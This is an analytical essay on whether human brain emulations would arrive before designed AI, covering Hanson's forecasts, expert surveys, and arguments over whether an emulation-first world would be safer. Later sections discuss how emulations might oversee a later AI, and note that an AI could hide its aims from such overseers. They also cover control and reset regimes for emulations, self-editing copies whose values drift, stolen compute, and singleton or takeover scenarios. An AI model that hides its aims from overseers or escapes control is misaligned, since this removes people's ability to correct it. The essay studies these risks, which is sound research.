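Hanson surveyed an informal sample of people he met at conferences and private events. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, reviewed surveys of AI timelines and gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of respondents chosen without an objective criterion. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question and got much shorter time estimates.

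| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

When AI Impacts showed Hanson the difference, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience explains part of the difference, although only eight people in the 2016 survey had worked in their field that long. The more experienced researchers were not necessarily right, though. If most of the progress was recent, the slow early years would lower their average, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

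Hanson's list also includes nobody who worked on brain scanning or on neuron models for emulation. The closest is Timothy Meese, who studies early vision in humans and estimated 5% progress with a noticeable slowdown. Hanson judged designed AI by how much progress researchers felt they had made, but judged emulation by when its component technologies would probably be ready. The second method tends to give earlier dates because it leaves out difficulties that nobody has met yet. Hanson didn't ask the same question about both technologies, so he could not tell how much of the gap between his estimates came from using different methods.

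### *The Age of Em* and its critics

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the world that would follow if emulation arrived before designed AI. In his talk, Hanson says that even in the worst case, the necessary computers, brain scans and cell models should be ready in roughly a century. Under Sandberg's timing model, it was less certain that the computers would ever be ready.

Most of the book applies standard economics to the result. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy the few hundred most productive people, humans live off their investments, and the economy doubles every month or so. Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 5% whether they held or not. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander quotes the second figure as 10% and finds it odd to describe such an uncertain world in so much detail. Scientific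 American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* mentions admiring reviews even from people who found the extrapolations improbable.

A critique published by Econlib (2016), an economics site, questions whether it matters much if emulations or other AI arrive first. The critic argues that employers would copy the most robot-like people, so emulations would differ only modestly from other AI. That may be right about their working habits, but it is less convincing about their abilities. A copy of even the most diligent accountant is still a human mind that nobody knows how to redesign, and the long interval between emulation and more capable AI depends on that difficulty.

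Readers who found the book too tame most often told Hanson that designed AI would follow within hours of emulation, so the age of emulations would be too short to be worth describing. In one version of this objection, a million brilliant emulations, each thinking a million times faster than a person, would finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second.

Hanson replied by measuring AI progress in doublings of the economy instead of years. At one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries contain twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles monthly would complete them in ten months. A typical emulation would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so it would experience at least a thousand years in those ten months.

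Hanson also doubted that a crash research program would bring designed AI much sooner. An emulation running a million times faster than a human would cost at least a million times as much to run, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford a million of them. In some fields where people have measured it, progress grows only with about the square root of the number of researchers. Emulations might help AI researchers by letting them inspect working brains, but he expected this to speed up AI progress by less than a factor of two, much as a programmer can learn little from reading somebody else's tangled code.

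This answers readers who wondered whether the period was worth a book, but it is much less help to anyone hoping that emulation would give humans time to prepare for designed AI. On Hanson's figures, the second transition comes ten months after the first by a human calendar, so the emulations would have to do nearly all the preparing.

### Hanson's position since 2019

By 2019, Hanson's case for emulations no longer depended on their coming first. In "Why Age of Em Will Happen" (9 July 2019, reprinted in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of his writing), he observed that old technologies often survive for a long time beside newer ones, as walking has beside cars and trains. He argued that human brains are losing work to computers partly because they are stuck on slow biological hardware, a handicap that emulation would remove. Whenever emulations arrived, they could therefore take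 back many of the jobs that people had lost to software. Hanson thought his book *The Age of Em* would be fairly relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

Hanson put the chance that the book would prove a useful guide at 80%, and offered to bet on it at even odds. The book's forecast is that emulations will do a significant share of the world's paid work for some period after they become as cheap as the median human worker. The forecast leaves open how capable other AI will be by then, but it assumes that no single team suddenly invents an AI better than everything else at almost every mental task, a scenario Hanson called "pretty crazy". In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away.

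In *Foom update*, published on 6 May 2022, Hanson (2022) commented directly for the first time on whether newer AI systems had changed the expected order of arrival of brain emulations (ems) and designed AI. He granted that simple designs trained on very large datasets had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. But he still thought AI broader and more capable than a human brain, which he abbreviated as AAGI, was a long way off, and he did not see the new systems "as saying much about whether ems or AAGI will appear first".

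In the interview *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. The interview is undated, but it treats the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as current news, which suggests 2022 or 2023. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and said he would bet on that. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He gave no percentage, but the phrase suggests only a small lead. In 2016 he had told critics of his book that emulations would come before designed AI even if emulations took many centuries.

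In the same interview, he explained why the new systems had not changed his view more. Startling demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and one of them drew him into AI research in 1983, when he was wrongly convinced that human-level AI was near. He preferred to watch how much the world pays for AI compared with human workers, a share that was still tiny and rising slowly. Clever demonstrations can't easily inflate this measure, but it also lags behind real advances, because companies have to adopt a technology before they pay much for it.

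In his later statements, Hanson says little about whether emulations or designed AI would come first. In *AI risk, again* (3 March 2023), Hanson (2023) expects AI to dominate the economy at some point in the next few centuries, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". At a workshop on emulation the same year, Hanson (2023) suggested that the age of emulations could begin in the next century. In an undated episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compares emulations with language models and discusses full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, somewhat sooner than his 2150 median.

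In 2024, Hanson returned to the arguments of the Yudkowsky debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Shapira put the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 50% and reported Hanson's estimate as below 1%. Hanson still presents the emulation scenario in public, most recently in *The Age of EM* (Hanson 2026), a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. The scenario's economics are conditional, as they were in 1994, so progress in designed AI does not refute them. That progress could, however, weaken his view that emulation is slightly ahead. In January 2020 he wrote that tracing how the brain's signals and states affect one another might take a century or more. In that case, emulation can come first only if designed AI takes at least as long.

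## How many expected emulation to come first, 2009 to 2014

Hanson expected emulation to arrive before designed AI, but it is less clear how many people agreed with him. Calling emulation a leading candidate in those years could mean that most informed people thought it would come first, or only that they took it seriously as one of a few possibilities. Premise 1 requires only the second meaning. Several surveys from the period are relevant, although their main subject was when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

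### The FHI poll of January 2011

FHI came closest to asking the question directly in a poll at its Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 people returned the anonymous paper form, a response rate of about 41%. That rate implies that roughly 85 people could have answered.

One question asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Respondents circled the most likely of three options, and 32 of them answered:

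| Form of the first human-level machine | Responses |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation) | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial, as unlike a brain as a plane is unlike a bird | 12 |

These options correspond closely to emulation, brain-inspired AI and designed AI. A quarter of those who answered chose emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom could not statistically distinguish this result from an even split. If the three options were equally popular, each would get 10.67 responses on average. The usual test adds up the squared differences from that figure, each divided by the figure itself:

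(8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 + (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 = 1.0

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. But with so few responses, the test could have detected only a big difference. If the other two options had stayed level with each other, emulation would have had to fall to four responses for the result to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The poll is still hard to reconcile with a majority for emulation. If the 32 people had been a random sample of a larger group, their answers would suggest that between 13% and 42% of that group favored emulation. They were not a random sample, but they probably favored emulation more than the larger group did, because FHI had published the emulation roadmap less than three years earlier and its conferences would tend to attract people who took the idea seriously.

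A count of favorites is also a poor measure of how probable the respondents thought emulation was. Anyone who circled emulation must have given it at least a one-in-three chance, while someone who circled another option could have given it anything from zero to one half. The average probability they gave to emulation coming first could therefore have been anywhere from 8% to 62%. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for probabilities about what kind of organization would build the first such machine, but not about its form.

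Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Eight of the 24 answers listed mention emulation or uploading, usually of an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. Respondents who named such a milestone weren't necessarily predicting that anyone would reach it, but their answers show that emulation was familiar to this audience and that a good number saw it as a plausible step toward human-level machines.

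Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking all the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because some participants had come in groups and probably shared views. Four like-minded colleagues would have made up half of the vote for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant differences between professions in the type of AI respondents expected, but only eight respondents worked in AI and robotics and six in philosophy, so a moderate difference would not have been significant.

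### The Müller–Bostrom survey

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, sending an online questionnaire to four groups (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
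|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Before asking about dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to such a machine. The 17 options included unknown methods and the view that no method would ever work. Overall, 29% of respondents ticked whole brain emulation, the same share as ticked evolutionary algorithms. More respondents ticked each of eight other options, including cognitive science at 48%, artificial neural networks at 40% and large datasets at 36%.

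Among attendees of the AGI conferences, 46% chose emulation, while none of the most-cited AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between the groups on this question. About 33 of the 49 people who chose emulation came from the AGI conferences, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many of those attendees replied.

The 46% of the AGI group who ticked emulation did not necessarily expect it to come first. Respondents could tick any number of the 17 options, and the percentages add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five. Someone could tick emulation, neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets while expecting emulation to arrive last or not at all. The question also used the word "contribute", so a researcher might have ticked emulation because they thought attempts to emulate the brain would reveal principles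 useful for brain-inspired AI.

Müller and Bostrom didn't put much weight on the list either, calling it an eclectic mix and the particular options "not of much significance". They had included the question partly to make people think about what the task involved before predicting a date. They also wanted to see whether people who favored a particular approach expected different dates, but found no relevant correlations.

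The zero among the most-cited researchers is more informative, because respondents could tick several boxes and so could include emulation even if they thought it unlikely. None of the 29 who replied did. If they were a random sample of prominent AI researchers, probably no more than about 10% of the whole group would have ticked emulation. But 71 of the 100 never replied, and their views may have differed. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 nonrespondents from this group and the philosophy group to take part. Three did, and Müller and Bostrom used their answers only to check for bias in the predicted dates.

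The groups probably differed partly because they knew about different things. Müller and Bostrom organized one of the two Oxford AGI conferences and hosted the other, so those attendees were more likely to have heard the case for emulation. Citation counts favor older researchers who built their reputations in established branches of AI, and who know a lot about designed AI but not necessarily about microscopes or neurons. Nothing in the survey suggests that the AGI attendees knew much more about those subjects. Only three of the 170 respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main discipline.

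The AGI group, which was the most interested in emulation, was also the most worried about AI. On average, its members gave a 24% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers. This overlap fits the importance of emulation in early writing on AI risk, but group averages don't show whether the individuals who chose emulation were the ones who worried.

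### AGI-09 and other surveys

An earlier survey of AGI researchers gave a different impression. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC. All but four were actively doing AI research. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, reports strong agreement that combining many approaches was better than relying on one. Probability theory had the most support among the specific techniques, but only from a few people. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011), also reports that a majority favored an "integrative approach".

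Emulation wasn't one of the choices, so this result doesn't show that respondents rejected it. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the question about the first AGIs offered seven specific techniques, including neural networks, evolutionary learning and a large hand-entered knowledge base, along with a design that combined several of them. All of these are ways of designing a mind, although some borrow from the brain. The organizers also asked whether it would be best to emulate the human brain as closely as possible, but their magazine summary doesn't give the answers.

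Other answers suggest that most participants were thinking of designed AI. When asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, most did not expect the money to make a big difference, and many said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. An emulation project like the one described in the Oxford roadmap would have had more obvious uses for the money, such as buying scanners and computers.

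Sandberg and Bostrom noted that AGI-09 respondents preferred combined designs while answers to their own poll were evenly spread, and that the AGI-09 list contained more specific methods. The choice of options can explain much of the disagreement between these surveys. Respondents who choose at random will give emulation a third of the votes if it is one of three options, and none if it isn't listed.

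Other surveys are even less help. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel questioned 60 participants in the AGI-11 conference by email, but AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* lists only two questions, one on when AGI would arrive and one on whether it would benefit humankind. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2007 online survey that drew 888 responses to a single question about when AI would surpass human intelligence. The 2009 workshop poll that Salamon reported was about whether emulation would be safer.

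The nearest thing to evidence that AI researchers thought the brain offered a quicker route comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The organizers asked for the earliest date by which people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Müller and Bostrom report that 44 of 89 respondents said within 50 years. On a separate question, only 23 of 123 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years.

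The gap is large, but it doesn't show that half the audience expected emulation. Understanding the brain well enough to build a simulation is different from building one, and 34 fewer people answered the question about the brain. That question also assumed that researchers would have to understand how the brain thinks, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

None of these surveys found a majority expecting emulation to come first. Only FHI's listed emulation as a possible answer to what the first human-level machine would be, and it received a quarter of the votes. The surveys also aren't independent tests, because Bostrom helped run two of them, and Müller and Bostrom say that the people FHI polled in 2011 overlapped significantly with the AGI-09 group.

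### What the predicted dates imply

The dates in these surveys provide indirect evidence, because a respondent who expected human-level machines well before emulation was ready must have expected something else to come first. The median year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050 in the FHI poll and 2040 in the Müller–Bostrom survey.

Sandberg's 2014 timing model predicted later dates for emulation, which arrived before 2040 in only 2.4% of the scenarios where it arrived at all. If both the model and the 2040 median were right, designed or brain-inspired AI would have to account for nearly all of the chance of machine intelligence by 2040.

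This comparison combines the views of different people. Most respondents answered before Sandberg published the model, and some may have expected emulation much sooner, which the roadmap's faster hardware trend would have allowed. Someone who thought a model of spiking neurons was enough and that scanning would keep up could predict, without contradiction, that human-level machines would arrive by 2040 and that emulation would come first. The AGI attendees, who ticked emulation most often, also gave the earliest median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines.

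### Attention and probability

Emulation could be prominent in discussions of AI risk even if most people didn't expect it to come first. In September 2014, Katja Grace introduced an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the routes to superintelligence (*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 2014). Under a heading about which routes people thought most likely, she quoted the 46% and 0% figures and the wording of the question, and noted that respondents could choose several answers. A reader who remembered only the heading and the 46% could easily have taken that figure for a forecast.

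Grace had a reason to pay attention to emulation even if it was unlikely. Most technologies improve gradually, but copying a brain without understanding it might bring a sudden jump in ability. She compared this to picking the lock on a nearby vault that held an advanced civilization's nanotechnology. Small improvements in lockpicking would produce no nanotechnology until the lock opened, and then a great deal at once.

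The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that emulation was particularly likely to cause a big jump if it arrived, but he thought a similar argument made emulation "somewhat unlikely". He saw many stages between extracting a few useful principles from the brain and copying it in detail, and thought growing knowledge of the brain could speed up AI at each stage before anyone had a working copy. Grace replied that she still expected a jump across much of that range, wherever a large part of the progress came from copying well. The remaining path Christiano saw to a true emulation was for scanning and computing to become good enough while neuroscience stayed very poor.

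## The claim that emulation first would be safer

Salamon reports that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, the vast majority of participants accepted premise 2, that a world with emulations would handle later AI more safely. No survey of what people expected was as one-sided. At FHI's 2011 conference, only a quarter of respondents expected emulation to come first. The two events drew on similar circles, so many people in those circles probably hoped for emulation without expecting it.

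The poll is still weak evidence. Salamon gives neither a headcount nor the wording, so it is unclear how much safer the participants thought emulation was, or what kind of AI they compared it with. The participants had also chosen to attend an event run by the Singularity Institute, which by then focused mainly on the dangers of designed AI. At the time, researchers at the institute and at FHI also leaned toward this view, but warned that further analysis might reverse the conclusion.

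### How emulations might help

Salamon and Carl Shulman gave their reasons in a 2011 conference abstract and in a talk. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon names four conditions in which the world could settle permanently: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability as AI systems improve their own design. A world with emulations would not be permanent, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones. It would lead either to AGI or to a permanent end to research. Salamon thinks that going through a period with emulations first would probably improve the odds of a controlled explosion.

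Part of her case is that psychologists and economists already know a good deal about people. A society could choose in advance whom to copy. It could also use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give self-interested people a reason to do what the rule-maker wants. Nobody can write such rules for a designed AI, because its motives depend on decisions its builders haven't made yet.

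This preparation would matter most in a race. A team racing to build designed AI can skip safety work and still get a powerful machine, but a team racing to build an emulation has less to gain from cutting corners, because a copy that works at all should be fairly close to the original person. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, includes a reason to doubt this. Reproducing someone's values may take a more faithful copy than reproducing their ability to do a job, so a company might sell emulations that were competent accountants but had worse values than the people they were copied from.

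That worry has some basis in biology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, notes that researchers understand fairly well how neurons respond from moment to moment, but not how synapses change over hours and days. Drugs, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect these slower changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for them might talk sensibly at first, then diverge from the original in the way that long-term drug use can change a person.

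Choosing the right people to copy also has limits. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) compares the task to picking the first astronauts, and recommends candidates of suitable age, without brain injuries or mental disorders, who know AI research and understand its dangers. But if scanning kills the volunteer, the people who come forward will be unusually willing to take risks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that an emulated brain may also be less moral than the original, since its environment and abilities will be so different. But unlike a space agency, the selectors could restart a copy from the same saved state as often as they liked and see how it behaved in each test.

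Salamon and Shulman also expected emulations to help oversee the AI that came next. An emulation running at high speed could keep up with a fast program, and a laboratory could assign many copies of a trusted emulation to oversee one system. In the talk, Salamon cites what Yudkowsky jokingly calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every eighteen months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. The joke depends on computers getting faster while people stay the same. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so the AIs they experimented on would not seem to them to get any faster.

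Speed helps an overseer only with behavior that a human could understand given enough time. If an AI can hide its aims from a clever person who has a year to study it, a thousand copies of that person may miss them too. The overseers would also need oversight. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that a single fast, copyable brain could become a vast population of thinkers that humanity would be unlikely to keep up with.

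Salamon considered how to control the emulations. She showed a picture of the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could see every inmate, and called it "sort of a dystopic vision". Operators could test an emulation repeatedly from the same starting point until they knew how it would respond, then give it a narrow role in a larger system whose behavior they could predict. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. She thought that even without such control, emulations might coordinate better than humans. They might also plan further ahead because they could live forever, and take new dangers more seriously after living through one technological upheaval.

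The remaining argument compares the cost of research with the cost of brute force. When computing gets ten times cheaper, a human researcher's salary stays the same, so brute force becomes ten times cheaper relative to research. An AI project then has more reason to run huge searches and accept a result that nobody understands. An emulated researcher runs on the same computers, so cheaper computing cuts both costs equally. Salamon and Shulman expected that fast emulations would give a project far more research per unit of computing power, and that the project would then lean toward designs based on theory. They thought this would make the later AI safer.

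### Four years that become four thousand

In Salamon's main example, several countries or companies are racing to build AGI. She notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to get the nuclear bomb. Suppose a project has a lead of that length when it produces the first emulations, and has enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed. The time available to the emulated researchers is the lead multiplied by the speed:

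4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

They could spend it designing careful safety measures while their rivals did four years of work.

For this to happen, the lead has to last. Emulations are files, and a rival who steals them catches up at once. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons, when Soviet spies obtained the American design and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The lead also has to be measured against whichever rival is closest to any dangerous AI, who may not be the runner-up in emulation. If another company is six months from a designed AGI, the 4,000 years shrink to 500.

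The speed Salamon describes depends on having "a lot of hardware", a condition that is harder to meet than it may appear. Running a staff of one hundred emulations at a thousand times normal speed takes as much computing power as running 100,000 at normal speed. In most of the runs of Sandberg's timing model in which emulation arrived, computing power was the last requirement to be met, so the project would have barely enough to run one emulation. Spare hardware would be likely only in the other runs, where scanning or neuroscience caused the delay while computers kept improving.

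The 2026 memo estimates that running an emulation at human speed on current chips would take roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors or their equivalent, mainly to keep the state of every synapse in memory. The same machine could reach at most about five times human speed, because the processors have to finish their calculations and exchange results for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At a thousand times human speed, they would have a tenth of a microsecond for each step, and a single round trip across the network takes about ten times as long.

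At five times human speed, the four-year lead gives 20 subjective years. The memo projects that 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 could run 50 emulations, which over four years would amount to

50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 researcher-years.

A laboratory could get the same amount of work far more cheaply from 250 human employees, since the memo estimates that an hour of emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. On these figures, the argument about the price of thinking also fails, because a project with spare computing power would do better to keep its human researchers. The estimates are rough, and djbinder made many of them with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Chips built specially for emulation could change them a lot. But the estimates are for the kind of machine an emulation would run on if it arrived soon, and that machine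 would fall far short of a thousandfold speed.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because scarcer, slower hardware would make its effects more gradual. Their argument is hard to combine with Salamon's, because the hardware that would give a responsible leader 4,000 years to think would also let emulations enter the economy in large numbers almost overnight.

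Finally, the leader has to use the time for safety. Emulated researchers would be as good at making AI more powerful as at making it safe, and a company or government that had just won the race to emulation might well want to win the race to AI. Those who did work on safety would find experiments slow, because at a thousand times human speed they would wait almost three subjective years for a test that takes an ordinary computer one day. They would have to rely heavily on theory, as Salamon and Shulman hoped, with few chances to find out where the theory was wrong. Nobody knows how 4,000 subjective years would affect a small group of people, either. The project could keep restoring them to an earlier saved state, but they would then lose whatever they had learned and not written down.

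### Human values as a starting point

In her talk, Salamon acknowledged the most obvious objection with a picture of marching soldiers. Emulations would share human values, and people with human values have fought wars and run death camps. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom also doubted that human nature was a desirable template. One commenter on the summary proposed learning from elephants, which neither hunt nor make war, and someone replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

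The usual answer is that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes this argument while conceding that emulations might inherit aggression and a desire for power. Salamon argued similarly that values vary starkly even among animals, and that the range of values a machine could have is probably much wider. Most people at least want humanity to continue existing. A project could also emulate a varied group instead of one person, so that the decent members could restrain the others. That would work only while no member could secretly make a million extra copies.

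This answer applies only to faithful copies. Salamon said that emulations could in principle make themselves smarter by editing their brains, but that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Bostrom likewise thought that a modified emulation's behavior would be much harder to predict. The memo points out that changing even a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much bigger intervention.

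The brain's complexity gives some protection, because a system that nobody understands is hard to improve. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that any change may have unexpected effects. But emulations could improve themselves by trial and error without understanding how the brain works. They could make thousands of slightly altered copies of themselves, keep whichever scored best on an intelligence test, and repeat. Because each round would select only for intelligence, their values could drift.

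Emulations that wanted to limit the drift in their values could wait a long time between rounds of alteration, so that each improved generation could look for a safer method. They could also stop once they were somewhat smarter than any human and work on a carefully designed AI instead. Either precaution requires everyone with the technology to hold back, which is easier if one body controls it. Most alterations would do harm, so the process would also favor experimenters who were untroubled by creating large numbers of damaged copies of themselves. The resulting world could be very bad to live in, though it might still be better than extinction, since partly corrupted human values could preserve some of what people care about.

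### Selection among copies

Values could change even if nobody edited a brain, because some kinds of people would make more copies of themselves than others. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favor emulations willing to die for their group.

People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy an hour later to make room for another. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Most people would object to being deleted, but an emulation that cared about the shared aims of its copies might accept it. Some humans already hold views that could lead them to agree. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or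 leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

Once copying had pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let one lineage of emulations outbid the rest for hardware. The survivors would tend to be what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members readily sacrifice themselves. A country could outlaw them, but it might then fall behind economically, perhaps within weeks, as other countries allowed them.

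In Shulman's military example, either of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A country of individuals would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses with hardware taken from the loser, and might consider them no worse than an ordinary workday's deletions.

The same loyalty could serve better ends. A police force or civil service made up of copies regularly restored from one saved state would have values that never changed, and there could be one such official for every other resident. Shulman thought this could prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but could equally maintain an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Hostile states could also inspect each other's territory using joint teams of emulations from both sides.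 Frequent resets would erase any secrets the inspectors learned, so neither side would need to fear spying.

Shulman weighed this against two dangers that Bostrom had described. One was a singleton (a single authority able to govern the whole world) with bad values. The other was unlimited competition, which might eventually eliminate happiness, humor and even conscious experience because they gave no competitive advantage. Superorganisms make a singleton easier to create, so they increase the first danger and reduce the second. Shulman advised choosing, testing and training the earliest emulations with great care, in the hope that kind ones would come to dominate. Premise 2 then depends heavily on who makes the first copies and what they want, and knowledge of human psychology offers little help with that.

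The analysis depends on nearly perfect competition, which real labor markets seldom have. It also assumes that willingness to be deleted isn't linked to traits that make people poor workers. But selection wouldn't need many volunteers, because even if only one good engineer in a million had the right attitude, that engineer could be copied many times.

### Stolen computers and abused copies

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if that time is easy to steal. An emulation needs processing time to run and multiply, so a group that could break into other people's computers could grow without paying for the time, and a government could raise an army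 on its enemy's machines.

Publishing the technology would prevent any single group from controlling it, which would also be safer if computers were secure but might be more dangerous if they weren't. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reason to think that the computers running emulations could be kept secure, and tentatively recommended open science and open-source software. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Premise 2 therefore depends on progress in computer security, a field few emulation researchers work in.

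The emulations themselves would be at risk from theft. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the host computer could erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without being detected. Chomanski compares emulations to small children, who depend on others for survival, except that an emulation might have an adult's mind and stay dependent for its whole existence. He asks readers to imagine an implant that lets one person kill a child or change the child's moods, intelligence or personality. In his view, giving someone this power would be acceptable if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but monstrous among cruel people. He concludes that whether it is right to create emulations depends on the institutions that restrain their hosts, and he expects competing institutions to protect emulations better than a monopoly would.

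The dangers of self-editing and selection both call for central control, but many of the proposed safeguards would be abuses if emulations are people, which is a problem for the safety case. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this conflict with a fictional company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is preparing to emulate a human brain. Some of its staff are reassured that humans have taught human values to human brains mostly without catastrophe. The company still trains its emulation, Emma, in a high-security laboratory with extensive safety tests. Parents and schools do not normally confine people, reset them and test them with staged temptations, so a project that relied on such methods could not cite the record of human upbringing as evidence that they work. Without these methods, the project would lose much of the control that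 Salamon described.

### Bostrom's three benefits and the second transition

By 2014, Bostrom had examined the supposed benefits of emulation and doubted each one. Grace's summary of *Superintelligence* lists three such benefits. People would understand emulations better than other AI, but this advantage fades once someone modifies the emulations, and engineers can design other AI to be understandable. Emulations would inherit human values, subject to the doubts about fidelity and human nature. They might also bring a slower takeoff (a more gradual rise from human-level machines to vastly more capable ones), because they would be faster and more numerous than humans but not much cleverer.

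A slow takeoff would give people more time to keep control. But it would also make many competing powers more likely to survive it, which Bostrom thought was bad. Grace, who expected copying to bring a sudden jump, was not convinced that the takeoff would be slower.

Bostrom then added the risk of the second transition, the later arrival of superhuman designed AI in a world that already has emulations. Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let *r*<sub>D</sub> be the risk of catastrophe if designed AI comes first, *r*<sub>E</sub> the risk from the arrival of emulation, and *r*<sub>2</sub> the risk from designed AI once emulations exist. If designed AI eventually arrives either way, emulation-first is safer only when

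(1 − *r*<sub>E</sub>) × (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) > 1 − *r*<sub>D</sub>

If emulation comes first, the world has to get through two transitions, the arrival of emulation and then the arrival of designed AI. Suppose, for illustration, that designed AI carries a 30% risk if it comes first and that the arrival of emulation carries 10%. Although emulation's own risk is a third as large, emulation-first is safer overall only if emulations reduce the later risk from 30% to below about 22%. If the arrival of emulation carries a 20% risk, they must reduce the later risk to below 12.5%. If they don't reduce it at all, emulation-first is more dangerous unless the arrival of emulation carries no risk.

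Bostrom saw several ways emulations could reduce the later risk. They would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. Overseers closer in ability to the AI would probably find it easier to control. If the emulations were smarter than humans, they might also do better safety research. And the group that led in emulation might extend its lead far enough to develop AI without close rivals, much as in Salamon's example. He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition less dangerous, but that the overall effect was unclear because a second transition would follow.

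Salamon and Shulman's three mechanisms mostly concern *r*<sub>2</sub>, the risk from later AI, while superorganisms, insecure computers and abused copies mostly add to *r*<sub>E</sub>, the risk from emulation itself. Nobody has estimated either number convincingly. Even if the workshop participants were right that emulations would make later AI safer, they could have been wrong to want emulation first, because the risk from emulation might outweigh that benefit.

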